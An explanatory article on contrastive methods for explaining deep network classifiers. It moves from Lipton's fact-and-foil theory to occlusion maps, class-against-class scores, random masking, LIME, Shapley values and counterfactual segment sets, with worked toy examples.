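# Explaining deep networks by contrast: occlusion, ablation, altered training data and counterexamples

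## What it means to explain a network by contrast

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers write the arithmetic, and a training procedure uses examples to set the many numbers in it. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) mention GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion such numbers, and call it impractical to go through them all.

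Researchers often explain why a network gave a particular answer by comparing what happened with an alternative. They may cover part of a photograph and check whether the label changes, switch off part of the network, retrain it on different examples, or look for a similar photograph that gets a different label. They then offer the difference between the two cases as the explanation. Philosophers call this a contrastive explanation because it answers "why this rather than that?" by citing a difference between the two.

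### Fact and foil

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton imagines a driver who asks why a car is belching thick black smoke and receives a complete account of the causes. The account is true but not much help, because many of those causes, such as fuel reaching the engine, also make the car run, and removing one would stop it. The driver needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. The smoke is the fact and normal running is the foil, and a useful answer names something present only when the car smokes, perhaps a clogged air filter.

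The same event can call for a different explanation when the foil changes. In another of Lipton's cases, a drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine rather than some other country that suffered the same drought. Explaining that requires citing the government's failure to stock food. People often leave the foil unstated, so an answer can address the wrong one. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) gives the example of answering "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" with "Because she was hot". The answer is good if the foil is leaving the door closed, but bad if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too.

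The philosopher Peter Lipton gave the idea its standard form in a 1990 essay, *Contrastive Explanation*, which starts from the view that to explain an event is to give its cause. His Difference Condition narrows down which cause. To explain why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil), an answer must name "a causal difference between P and not-Q" (quoted in Miller, 2018, also titled *Contrastive Explanation*). This difference consists of a cause of P and the absence of any corresponding event from the history of not-Q. Lipton's example is paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis. If Smith has paresis and Jones does not, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones never had syphilis. If both men had it, the syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it does not explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis.

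The second half of the condition separates Lipton from David Lewis, who had proposed citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lewis said that he visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton replied by supposing that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash.

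As Lipton notes, this is close to the logic of a controlled experiment. In John Stuart Mill's method of difference, we compare two instances that share every possible cause except one, and infer that this one is a cause if the effect occurs only where it is present. Lipton adds that Jones is a stand-in for Smith himself in a world where he stayed healthy, which nobody can observe. With a trained network, a researcher can make this kind of comparison directly by running the same network on the same photograph twice, with one deliberate change, and comparing the outputs.

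Two problems that Lipton left open also apply to networks, though. He had no general definition of a "corresponding" event, and he noted that real cases seldom differ in only one respect. Covering a bird's beak with a grey square, for example, removes the beak but also adds a grey square to the image.

### Why a contrast is easier to explain

Lipton's reason is that a contrastive explanation can leave out whatever the two cases share. A full explanation would have to list conditions that together guarantee the event, and hardly anyone can do that outside idealised systems. A contrastive explanation need only cite something that made the difference given everything the cases have in common, which Lipton calls "sufficiency on the cheap". One can hold the common part fixed without knowing what is in it.

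Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other, adds reasons that concern the person asking. People tend to ask why when they expected something else, so the foil shows which part they do not understand. The answer can also be shorter. Miller imagines a program that labels a photograph as a crow. A full account of the label would cite the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Most of that is useless to someone who asks why it is a crow rather than a magpie, because a magpie has a beak and feathers too. The answer need only cite the magpie's white markings and its wingspan. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) builds on Miller's account to study explanation methods for networks that handle both pictures and text.

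Not everyone accepts the theory. According to Miller, Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" only means "Why P and not Q?", so an ordinary explanation is enough. Lipton replied that explaining both P and not Q in full is the long task the questioner wanted to avoid. Others hold that why-questions asked out of plain curiosity have no foil. Contrasts can still be used to explain networks if either view is right, because this use does not require every explanation to be contrastive.

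A more important gap here is that Miller's formal model assumes the explainer already knows the causes and only has to choose which to report. For a deep network, nobody starts with that knowledge. Miller describes how an explainer can report less, but finding the causes still requires experiments of the kind Mill described.

### The parts of a network

A network takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. We write θ for all the weights in the network. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces one number per class c, the logit z(c), and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

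A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(N))]

where N is the number of classes. Take a network with three classes and, for some photograph, logits of 3 for spoonbill, 2 for flamingo and −1 for fox. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, which sum to 27.8, so the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Only differences between logits count. Adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities where they are, and a class can lose probability without any change in its own logit, simply because a rival's logit went up.

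Training is a procedure A that takes data D and a seed s and returns weights: θ = A(D, s). The seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The procedure then runs the network on examples whose correct labels it has, computes a loss J that is large when the output is wrong, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers J. It repeats this a great many times. Put together, the logits are

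z = f(x; θ), with θ = A(D, s)

and a researcher who wants a second case to compare with the first can change x, change θ directly, or change D and train again.

### Four kinds of comparison

Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, observe that papers explaining deep networks to other scientists have often taken contrastive approaches. They list occlusion (with Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 study of image classifiers as the example), ablation, and training the same system on different data (with a 2016 study of visual question answering by Goyal and colleagues). They mention counterexamples last, as an addition to the third item. The work is a literature review for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and the passage is a single paragraph in a long history of systems that explain themselves.

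| Procedure | What changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A region of the input x | The weights θ and the rest of x | How much does this output depend on this region? |
| Ablation | A unit, layer or other component | The inputs and the remaining components | How much does the network's behaviour depend on this component? |
| Altered training data | Some or all of D | The procedure A and, ideally, the seed | What did the network learn from these data? |
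| Counterexamples | The input x, which the researcher picks for its output | The weights θ | Is this claim about the network false, or which change gives a different answer? |

The rows differ more than their grouping suggests. Ablation leaves all the weights outside the removed component unchanged, whereas retraining may change every weight in the network, partly by chance if the seed also changed. The search for counterexamples reverses the order of work, since the researcher starts with an output that would be informative and looks for an input that produces it.

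Mueller and colleagues hoped that such reasoning would take AI systems past descriptions of their internal workings, towards "genuine explanations that are informative and that resonate with users of the systems". On their account, a heat map, a passage of text or anything else is an explanation only if it improves a particular person's understanding, and a successful one should let the user predict what the system will do, including where it will go wrong. They also imagined users making contrasts themselves, by returning a copy of the system to its untrained state and training it on other data. Their hope was a conjecture, since the studies they listed were done by scientists for scientists, and their paragraph cites no experiment in which any of the four methods helped a user.

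### Two meanings of "contrastive"

The procedures in the table compare two runs of a network, or two networks. Much of the technical literature uses "contrast" to mean asking why a network assigned an input to class P rather than class Q. Miller distinguishes a counterfactual, in which a cause is missing, from a foil, which is another outcome. Comparing two runs varies a possible cause, as in a counterfactual, while asking about P and Q specifies a foil.

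AlRegib and Prabhushankar use a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a flat beak. Asked "Why spoonbill?", an explanation method may highlight the round pink body. A flamingo has much the same body, so "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" should bring out the neck, which in a flamingo is S-shaped. Some invented logits show how the two questions come apart when a researcher covers each region in turn:

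| | Spoonbill logit | Flamingo logit | Spoonbill's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Body covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neck covered | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Which region seems important depends on which output is recorded. The spoonbill logit alone drops by 2 for the body and 0.5 for the neck, so the body seems more important. But the body makes no difference to spoonbill's lead over flamingo, and the neck accounts for all of that lead. Both results come from comparing two runs, and both are correct because they answer different questions.

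Explaining why a network answered P rather than Q does not always require a second input. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, left the photograph unchanged and computed how the network would have to change for its answer to move from P to Q. They traced that change back to the last layer that still preserves positions in the image, used it to weight the patterns active there, and enlarged the result into a heat map. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the map for "rather than boxer" highlighted the snout. For most of the other 998 classes, the maps were nearly the same and highlighted the dog's face, which makes sense if the alternative is something unlike a dog, such as a minibus. The paper supports the method only with example images. It does not test whether covering the snout reduces the network's preference for bull mastiff over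 boxer, so it is hard to say how far the maps match what the network computes.

### Necessary and sufficient

A feature is necessary for an answer if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if keeping it alone preserves the answer. Two hypothetical networks detect only two features, a flat beak and a pink body, and output "spoonbill" whenever the spoonbill logit is above zero. Each visible feature adds 2 to the logit, which starts at −1 in the first network and −3 in the second.

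| Visible features | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Beak and body | 3, spoonbill | 1, spoonbill |
| Beak only | 1, spoonbill | −1, not spoonbill |
| Body only | 1, spoonbill | −1, not spoonbill |
| Neither | −1, not spoonbill | −3, not spoonbill |

Either feature alone is sufficient in the first network, whereas both are necessary in the second. (Psychologists draw the same distinction for human behaviour; Miller takes it from Kelley, who wrote of multiple sufficient and multiple necessary causes.) Covering the beak lowers the logit by 2 in both networks, so the size of the drop does not distinguish them. A researcher who looks only at the answer, and covers one feature at a time in the first network, sees "spoonbill" on every run and may conclude that neither the beak nor the body matters. Only covering both at once shows that the answer depended on them.

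## Covering one region of an image at a time

The most direct way to test whether a classifier depends on part of a photograph is to hide that part and run the classifier again. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual version, in which a grey square moves from left to right and top to bottom by a fixed step, and the changes in the output form a heat map of the whole image.

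### The sliding patch

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the intact photograph x and record an output f(x), such as the probability of the predicted class.
2. Cover a square in the top left corner with grey and run the network on the altered photograph x′.
3. Record f(x) − f(x′).
4. Move the square along by the step and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
5. Arrange the differences in a grid, enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and colour it in.

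A value is positive if covering the region lowered the output, which means the region counted in favour of the class, and negative if covering it raised the output. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) makes such a map for the class "tiger cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog, and treats a rise in the output as a possible sign that the region contains another, confusing class.

For an image W pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and a step of s pixels, the patch stops at (W − p)/s + 1 positions along each side. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and a step of 8, that is 25 positions, so the map takes 25 × 25 = 625 runs, plus one for the intact image. A smaller step quickly becomes expensive:

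| Patch width | Step | Positions per side | Runs with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 7 | 49 |
| 32 | 8 | 25 | 625 |
| 29 | 3 | 66 | 4,356 |
| 32 | 1 | 193 | 37,249 |

The settings in the third row come from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), which calls moving the patch one pixel at a time "prohibitively slow" and enlarges the 66-by-66 grid instead. Moving one pixel at a time is practical on small images. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) does this with a 5-pixel window and gives each pixel the average drop over all the windows that contain it.

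### How patch size and step change the map

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested different patch sizes on two images simple enough to check by eye, each showing a tennis ball on a blank background 224 pixels wide. The ball was 19 pixels wide in one image and 84 in the other, and the patches ranged from 5 to 53 pixels. On the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball. On the large ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps.

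Both results follow from the relative sizes of the patch and the ball. A 53-pixel patch overlaps a 19-pixel ball at 71 pixel positions along each axis, so the drop in the score can spread over an area far wider than the ball. A 29-pixel patch hides at most about 15% of an 84-pixel ball, and the network can still recognise the rest.

In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows in advance how large the important feature is. Bansal and colleagues also took 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and compared maps made with 29-pixel patches to those made with patches of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. The maps changed a lot with patch size, more than the maps from two other explanation methods did when their own settings were changed. Changing the patch size from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 barely altered the maps, but a standard score for how well a map locates the main object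 still varied by about 10% on two common networks.

The appendix to *Grad-CAM* tries six patch sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and settles on 35 as a good trade-off between sharp and smooth maps. That choice is based on how the map looks, and a different photograph might need a different size. Using very small patches does not solve this problem. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which averages over likely replacement values instead of painting a grey square, goes down to a single pixel. Even one pixel affected the prediction, but it was hard to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against.

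The step mostly affects what the map can miss. If the step equals the patch width, the patches do not overlap, so no patch fully covers a beak that straddles the border between two of them. A map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its patch size and step, and a feature that appears at several patch sizes is more credible than one that appears at only one.

### Object or surroundings?

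*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used the sliding patch to test whether a network recognises the object in a photograph or relies on the object's surroundings. (Mueller and colleagues cite this study, dated 2014, as their example of occlusion.) The network had eight layers and had learned from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Its first five layers were convolutional, meaning that each slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are large wherever the filter's pattern occurs.

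At each position of the grey square on three photographs, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activity in one fifth-layer feature map. They used the map that had responded most strongly to the intact photograph.

The first photograph shows a Pomeranian, a small fluffy dog, with a ball. For most positions of the square, the label stayed "Pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the label changed to "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. Unlike the probability map, the label map supplies the foil, showing that the face made the difference between "Pomeranian" and "tennis ball".

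In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third photograph, which contained several objects, the strongest feature map responded to faces, while the correct class depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this to the classifier using many feature maps at once. A strong response inside a network is thus poor evidence that the output depends on it, and the way to find out is to cover the region and look at the output.

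They concluded that the network was locating the objects. Three photographs are not much support for a general claim, and results differ for other networks. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) studied a network that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Its training photographs mostly showed waterbirds by water and landbirds on land. By their measure, which splits the logits between regions without covering anything, the background accounted for 46% of the prediction score on average. When they swapped the backgrounds, accuracy fell from 98% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Whether a network uses the object or its surroundings depends on the network and its training data, so researchers have to test each case.

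### Does covering the same part have the same effect?

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to ask whether their network treats, say, the left eye of one dog as the same kind of thing as the left eye of another. Nobody had programmed it to match up parts. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For photograph i they recorded the list of unit activities in one layer before and after, v(i) and v′(i), and took the difference:

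ε(i) = v(i) − v′(i)

They kept only the sign of each entry, which tells whether that unit's activity went down or up. For every pair of photographs they then counted the entries where the signs disagreed (the Hamming distance) and added up the counts:

Δ = Σ H(sign ε(i), sign ε(j)), over all pairs with i ≠ j

If covering the eye changes four units by (+, −, +, +) in one dog and (+, +, +, +) in another, for example, they disagree on one unit in four. A low score means that covering the part has a similar effect on every dog. The published scores are averages:

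| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, covering an eye changed the units more consistently than covering a random part of the dog did. The result for the nose is weaker, since its range overlaps with the range for random parts. By layer 7, the difference between these features and random parts had almost disappeared. The paper suggests this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

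The sample was only five dogs, and some of the agreement at layer 5 could come from hiding the same place in the frame rather than the same part of the dog. The dogs all faced the camera, so their eyes were probably in similar places, and layer 5 still retains information about position.

### Which output to record

Zeiler and Fergus mapped a probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026) take f to be the logit in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that give each input feature a score. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives pseudocode that uses the relative fall in probability, 1 − p′/p, and rescales the finished map so that its values sum to one. Rescaling makes the shapes of two maps easy to compare but hides whether the covered regions mattered a lot or hardly at all.

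Another option is the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]:

| Probability, intact → covered | Fall | Relative fall | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 3.58 |
| 0.999 → 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.31 |
| 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The drop from 0.999 to 0.99 reduces the odds from 999:1 to 99:1, so the region was multiplying the odds by about ten. The change in probability looks negligible, and would be invisible on most colour scales, because softmax squeezes large differences in evidence into tiny differences in probability when the network is nearly certain. A probability map is reasonable for checking whether the decision would change, but log-odds are better for finding where the evidence is.

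Log-odds also differ from the logit, because they take the rival classes into account. From the softmax formula,

log-odds of c = z(c) − ln[sum of exp(z(k)) over all other classes k]

Like the probabilities, the log-odds stay the same when a region raises every logit equally.

### Scoring one class against another

To find out why the network chose P rather than a particular alternative Q, we can slide the patch as before and record the difference between their logits, z(P) − z(Q). If only the probabilities are available, ln[p(P)/p(Q)] gives the same number. A region that supports both classes equally does not show up on the map, as with the spoonbill's body in the earlier comparison with a flamingo.

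Setpal and Liu show why maps of a single logit can mislead. Suppose that in a two-class network the bird adds 2 to the waterbird logit and 1 to the landbird logit, while the background adds 1 to each. Adding 5 to both background contributions makes the background (6) look three times as important as the bird (2) in a map of the waterbird logit, but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between the waterbird and landbird maps is 1 for the bird and 0 for the background, both before and after the change. Their method, ContrastiveCAMs, uses these differences, which they prove determine the probabilities for networks with a certain kind of final layer. A zero in such a map does not guarantee that covering the pixels there would have no effect, because each cell in a late layer gathers information from a wide area of the photograph.

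The difference between two classes' logits can also miss important regions. Suppose the logits are 5 for beagle, 4 for foxhound and 3 for sofa, and covering the dog's body lowers both dog logits by 3. Beagle still leads foxhound by 1, so the map shows no effect there, even though the label has changed to "sofa". It therefore helps to check the plain map as well as the class-against-class map.

Most methods that use this kind of score replace the hundreds of runs with gradients. A gradient measures how fast an output would change if some number inside the network changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes all the gradients. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a class's logit with respect to each late feature map, averages it over positions, and uses the result as that map's weight in a sum of the maps. This requires access to the network's internals.

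Contrast-CAM, the method of Prabhushankar and colleagues that highlighted the bull mastiff's snout, uses the same procedure but starts from the loss the network would incur if Q were the correct label. When the network is almost certain of P, the gradient of that loss is close to the gradient of z(P) − z(Q). The method can also be used to answer "why P rather than P?", in which case it highlights whatever keeps the network from full confidence, such as the cat in the bull mastiff photograph.

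They also applied the method to a network that rates image quality. The network gave a distorted picture of a lighthouse a score of 0.58. The map explaining why the score was not 0.75 marked the lighthouse, and the map explaining why it was not 1 also marked the cliff and parts of the sky.

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logit in Grad-CAM with z(P) − γ·z(Q). The number γ, 0.6 by default, sets how much of the second class's logit is subtracted. For example, the blue grosbeak resembles the grandala except for its wings. Grad-CAM highlights the blue body for both species, while Finer-CAM highlights the wings. Finer-CAM uses the network's weights for the grandala class, so it doesn't need a picture of a grandala.

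The Finer-CAM paper also tested its maps by hiding the 5% of pixels that each map ranked highest and measuring how much more confidence the correct class lost than the most similar class. On a set of 525 bird species, Grad-CAM scored 0.174 and Finer-CAM scored 0.192, and gains on two other datasets were also around 10%. The improvement is consistent but small, and the test favors Finer-CAM because the method is designed to find the pixels that distinguish the correct class from similar ones.

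The same score works for things other than regions. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, split a network's late-layer activity into ten recurring patterns per class and measured how much each pattern contributed to one class's lead over another. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, which the network often confused, several patterns raised both logits, so their effects on the lead partly cancelled out. One pattern extracted from beagle images favoured the foxhound. When they compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which are less easily confused, more of the patterns favoured the beagle. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the patterns with the highest scores shifted the lead more than removing random ones did.

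### Explaining a logit and explaining a probability

A user may have no single alternative in mind. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare the predicted class t with all the others at once. They subtract the other classes' maps from the map for t, weighting each class s by its share of the remaining probability:

weighted map(t) = map(t) − Σ α(s)·map(s), with α(s) = p(s)/(1 − p(t))

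With the earlier logits of 3 for spoonbill, 2 for flamingo and −1 for fox, the flamingo's map gets a weight of about 0.95 and the fox's about 0.05. Wang and Wang prove that for gradient methods, this weighting gives the same map as explaining the probability of t instead of its logit, up to a scale factor. Researchers had often treated the two as interchangeable, and some software explained logits with methods designed for probabilities.

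The difference between the ordinary Grad-CAM map and the weighted map can be large. In one test, a network looking at a photograph of a black-footed albatross gave a probability of 0.73 to northern fulmar and 0.22 to albatross. Blurring the pixels that a map marked as counting against "albatross" should have raised the albatross probability, but with the ordinary map it fell below 0.05. With the weighted map it rose to 0.84.

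In another test, they used nine networks and slightly changed the pixels of 50,000 photographs in the direction each explanation indicated. Following the logit explanation raised the logit, but changes in accuracy matched changes in probability rather than changes in the logit.

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the work with their own code and confirmed the main results, though their heat maps looked different and they had to correct an equation. For bird photographs with two plausible classes, they kept only the features that a map marked as favouring the second choice. The second choice's share of the two classes' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.76 with the weighted version.

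When one class dominated, the two versions were almost the same, because the rival classes' maps largely cancelled each other. Eriksson and colleagues also point out that a method built to explain the probability should be expected to do better on tests that measure the probability. This is a fair point, so the tests give little evidence about which map helps a person more, but they do show that a map of the logit cannot substitute for a map of the probability.

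### What the sliding patch offers, and what it misses

Gradient maps are much faster to compute, but they use the network's internals to estimate the effect of tiny changes. Sliding a patch over the image lets us measure the effect of an actual change. This works on any classifier that returns a score, even if its weights are secret. It also does not assume that the network's internal grids line up with the image, an assumption that can fail. When Eriksson and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, a type of network that mixes information from distant parts of the image in every layer, most of the maps were nonsense.

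Covering a region with a grey square changes the image directly, but the network may react to the square itself. Even with a perfect replacement, each run measures what one region adds while everything else is still visible. The map can therefore miss duplicated evidence, as in the earlier example of a network that needed only the beak or the pink body. Finding such evidence requires covering regions together, and 625 patch positions make 195,000 possible pairs.

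## Covering several regions together

An image cut into 64 regions has 2^64 possible masks, about 18 billion billion, so nobody can try them all. Researchers either sample some of the masks and average the results, or search for a small set of regions that determines the network's answer. These approaches can give very different explanations of the same network.

Two imaginary networks, simpler versions of the earlier spoonbill detectors, illustrate the difference. Both receive a photograph in which region A shows a dog's head, region B its body, and region C the grass behind it. The OR network outputs 1, for "dog", when A or B is visible. The AND network outputs 1 only when both are visible. The grass does not affect either output.

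| Visible regions | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A map made with a sliding patch would be blank for the OR network, because either region alone is enough to keep the output at 1. For the AND network, which needs both regions, the map would show a drop of 1 for A and another for B, although the output was only 1 to begin with.

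### Random masks averaged by score

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover regions in random combinations:

1. Draw a small grid of cells, keeping each cell with probability p and hiding it otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, smooth the edges between cells, and shift it by a random amount.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens hidden pixels to black, and run the network.
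4. Repeat for N masks, then give each pixel the average output, counting each mask in proportion to how visible it left that pixel.

As a formula, the score of pixel λ is

S(λ) = [1 / (E[M]·N)] · Σ f(x ⊙ M(i)) · M(i, λ)

where M(i, λ) is the pixel's visibility in mask i, from 0 to 1, ⊙ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average visibility. The coarse grid keeps down the number of possible masks. It also avoids scattering single dark pixels over the image, which can change a network's output erratically.

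The method takes an image and any network that returns a score, and produces one map per class. It runs the network once per mask. With 5,000 masks, half of which keep a given pixel, the standard error of that pixel's score is at most 0.01. Halving the error takes four times as many masks.

In one photograph of several sheep, a commonly used network also detected a cow. The "cow" map highlighted the one black sheep, while the "sheep" map highlighted the white ones. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

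If we ignore the smoothing, a pixel's score is simply the average output over the masks that leave it visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. That makes the two imaginary networks easy to work out. With p = 1/2:

| Region | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C (grass) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The grass gets a positive score because enough of the dog is often visible at the same time. A and B score 0.25 higher than the grass in both networks, so the two maps are identical if we colour each from its lowest value to its highest. The raw scores differ, but a score of 0.5 could equally come from a network that is only half confident whenever A is visible.

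### A local linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates the network near one image with a weighted sum. A standard algorithm first divides the image into segments of similar, adjoining pixels. LIME then greys out random combinations of segments, runs the network on each altered image, and looks for weights w that make

g(z) = w(1)·z(1) + w(2)·z(2) + … + w(n)·z(n)

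match the network's outputs, where z(i) is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is grey. Altered images close to the original count for more in the fit. Their importance falls off as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how wide a neighbourhood to consider. To keep the explanation readable, LIME allows only a fixed number of segments, such as ten, to have a weight other than zero.

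LIME produces a short list of segments with positive or negative weights. Like random masking, it needs only the network's outputs, and the computation required depends on the number of altered images. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image classifier took about ten minutes.

If we fit the OR and AND networks using the four masks in the first table, all counted equally, the formula above gives A and B weights of 2/3 each for the OR network and 1/3 each for the AND network. If we add a constant term, as ordinary regression does, every weight becomes 1/2. The two fits then differ only in the constant, which a heat map does not show.

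The weights also depend on the neighbourhood. If we keep the constant but give almost no importance to the mask that hides both regions, the weights become 0 and 0 for the OR network and 1 and 1 for the AND network, the same as when we cover one region at a time. Someone who sees only the weights can't tell whether they reflect the network or the choice of σ.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may fit badly if the network is highly non-linear even near the image, and they suggest reporting how well it fits. Here, the fit with the constant term misses all four outputs by 0.25 for either network, so reporting the error would reveal the poor fit but wouldn't distinguish the two networks. They also note that switching segments on and off cannot explain some behaviour, such as why a network labels sepia photographs "retro".

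### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. Here the players are regions, and v(S) is the network's output when only the regions in set S are visible. For n regions, the value of region i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The formula is easier to grasp as a procedure. Start with everything hidden, reveal the regions one at a time in random order, and note how much the output rises when region i appears. The average rise over all possible orders is φ(i).

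The grass never changes the output, so only the order of A and B matters:

| Order | A adds, OR network | A adds, AND network |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B also gets one half in each network, and the grass gets 0. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output with everything hidden, which here is 1. This corrects the totals of 0 and 2 from covering one region at a time. Shapley values share out credit reasonably, but they give duplicated and joint evidence the same scores.

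Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all 2^n sets of regions, so people usually estimate them from random orders. With 64 regions, each order takes 64 runs, plus one for the blank image. The values also depend on what replaces an absent region, since v(S) is undefined until someone chooses the replacement.

LIME and Shapley values are closely related. Sarpong and Commey note that a linear regression with the right weights can produce Shapley values. But methods that assign scores to features often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six such methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking.

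One way to recover the lost information is to give pairs a score of their own:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR network and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the AND network. A negative value means that the regions duplicate each other, and a positive value means that they work together. With 64 regions there are 2,016 pairs, which is manageable, but 41,664 triples. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce the work with CoPAIR, a method that merges 64 regions into 16 larger groups and tests the most promising pairs of groups. They assume that effects involving three or more groups are small at the start of the search. Merging can also put part of the object in the same group as background.

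### Optimised masks

Instead of averaging over masks, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed in 2017 to look for a single good one. As Gu and colleagues describe it, their method adjusts a mask so that it blurs or removes a small part of the image while lowering the score for the class as far as possible. In simplified form, it minimises

(score after hiding) + λ · (hidden area)

where λ sets the price of hiding more of the image.

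This distinguishes the OR network from the AND network. Suppose each hidden region adds a penalty of 0.1 to the network's output. For the OR network, the total is 1 with nothing hidden, 1.1 with A or B hidden, and 0.2 with both hidden, so the best mask hides both. For the AND network, the total is 0.1 with one region hidden and 0.2 with both hidden, so the best mask hides only A or only B. The result doesn't show that hiding the other region would have worked just as well.

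The method takes an image, a class and a network whose gradients are available, and returns a mask that may be partly transparent. It may adjust the mask many times, and each adjustment takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. It isn't guaranteed to find the best mask. In a smooth version of the OR network, dimming A slightly while B is fully visible changes nothing, so a search that starts from the intact image stays there. Starting with both regions half hidden avoids this problem, but with a real network nobody knows in advance which starting points will avoid it.

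Partly transparent masks can also become less useful when a researcher converts them into masks that fully show or fully hide each region. Gu and colleagues converted masks from a related method on 100 photographs and used the results as starting points for ranking all the regions. They measured how quickly the class score recovered as they revealed the regions in ranked order. The rankings scored between 0.81 and 0.82, compared to 0.84 for a simple search without these starting points.

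### The evidence counterfactual

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, search for a set of segments whose removal changes the predicted class. They adapted the idea from a method for text, where the explanation is a set of words. For an image I that a classifier C assigns to class c, an explanation is a set of segments E such that

- C(I without E) ≠ c, and
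- C(I without E′) = c for every smaller set E′ inside E.

The second condition makes the set irreducible, meaning that no segment can be left out. The OR network has one such explanation, {A, B}, while the AND network has two, {A} and {B}, so the explanations now reflect the difference between the networks.

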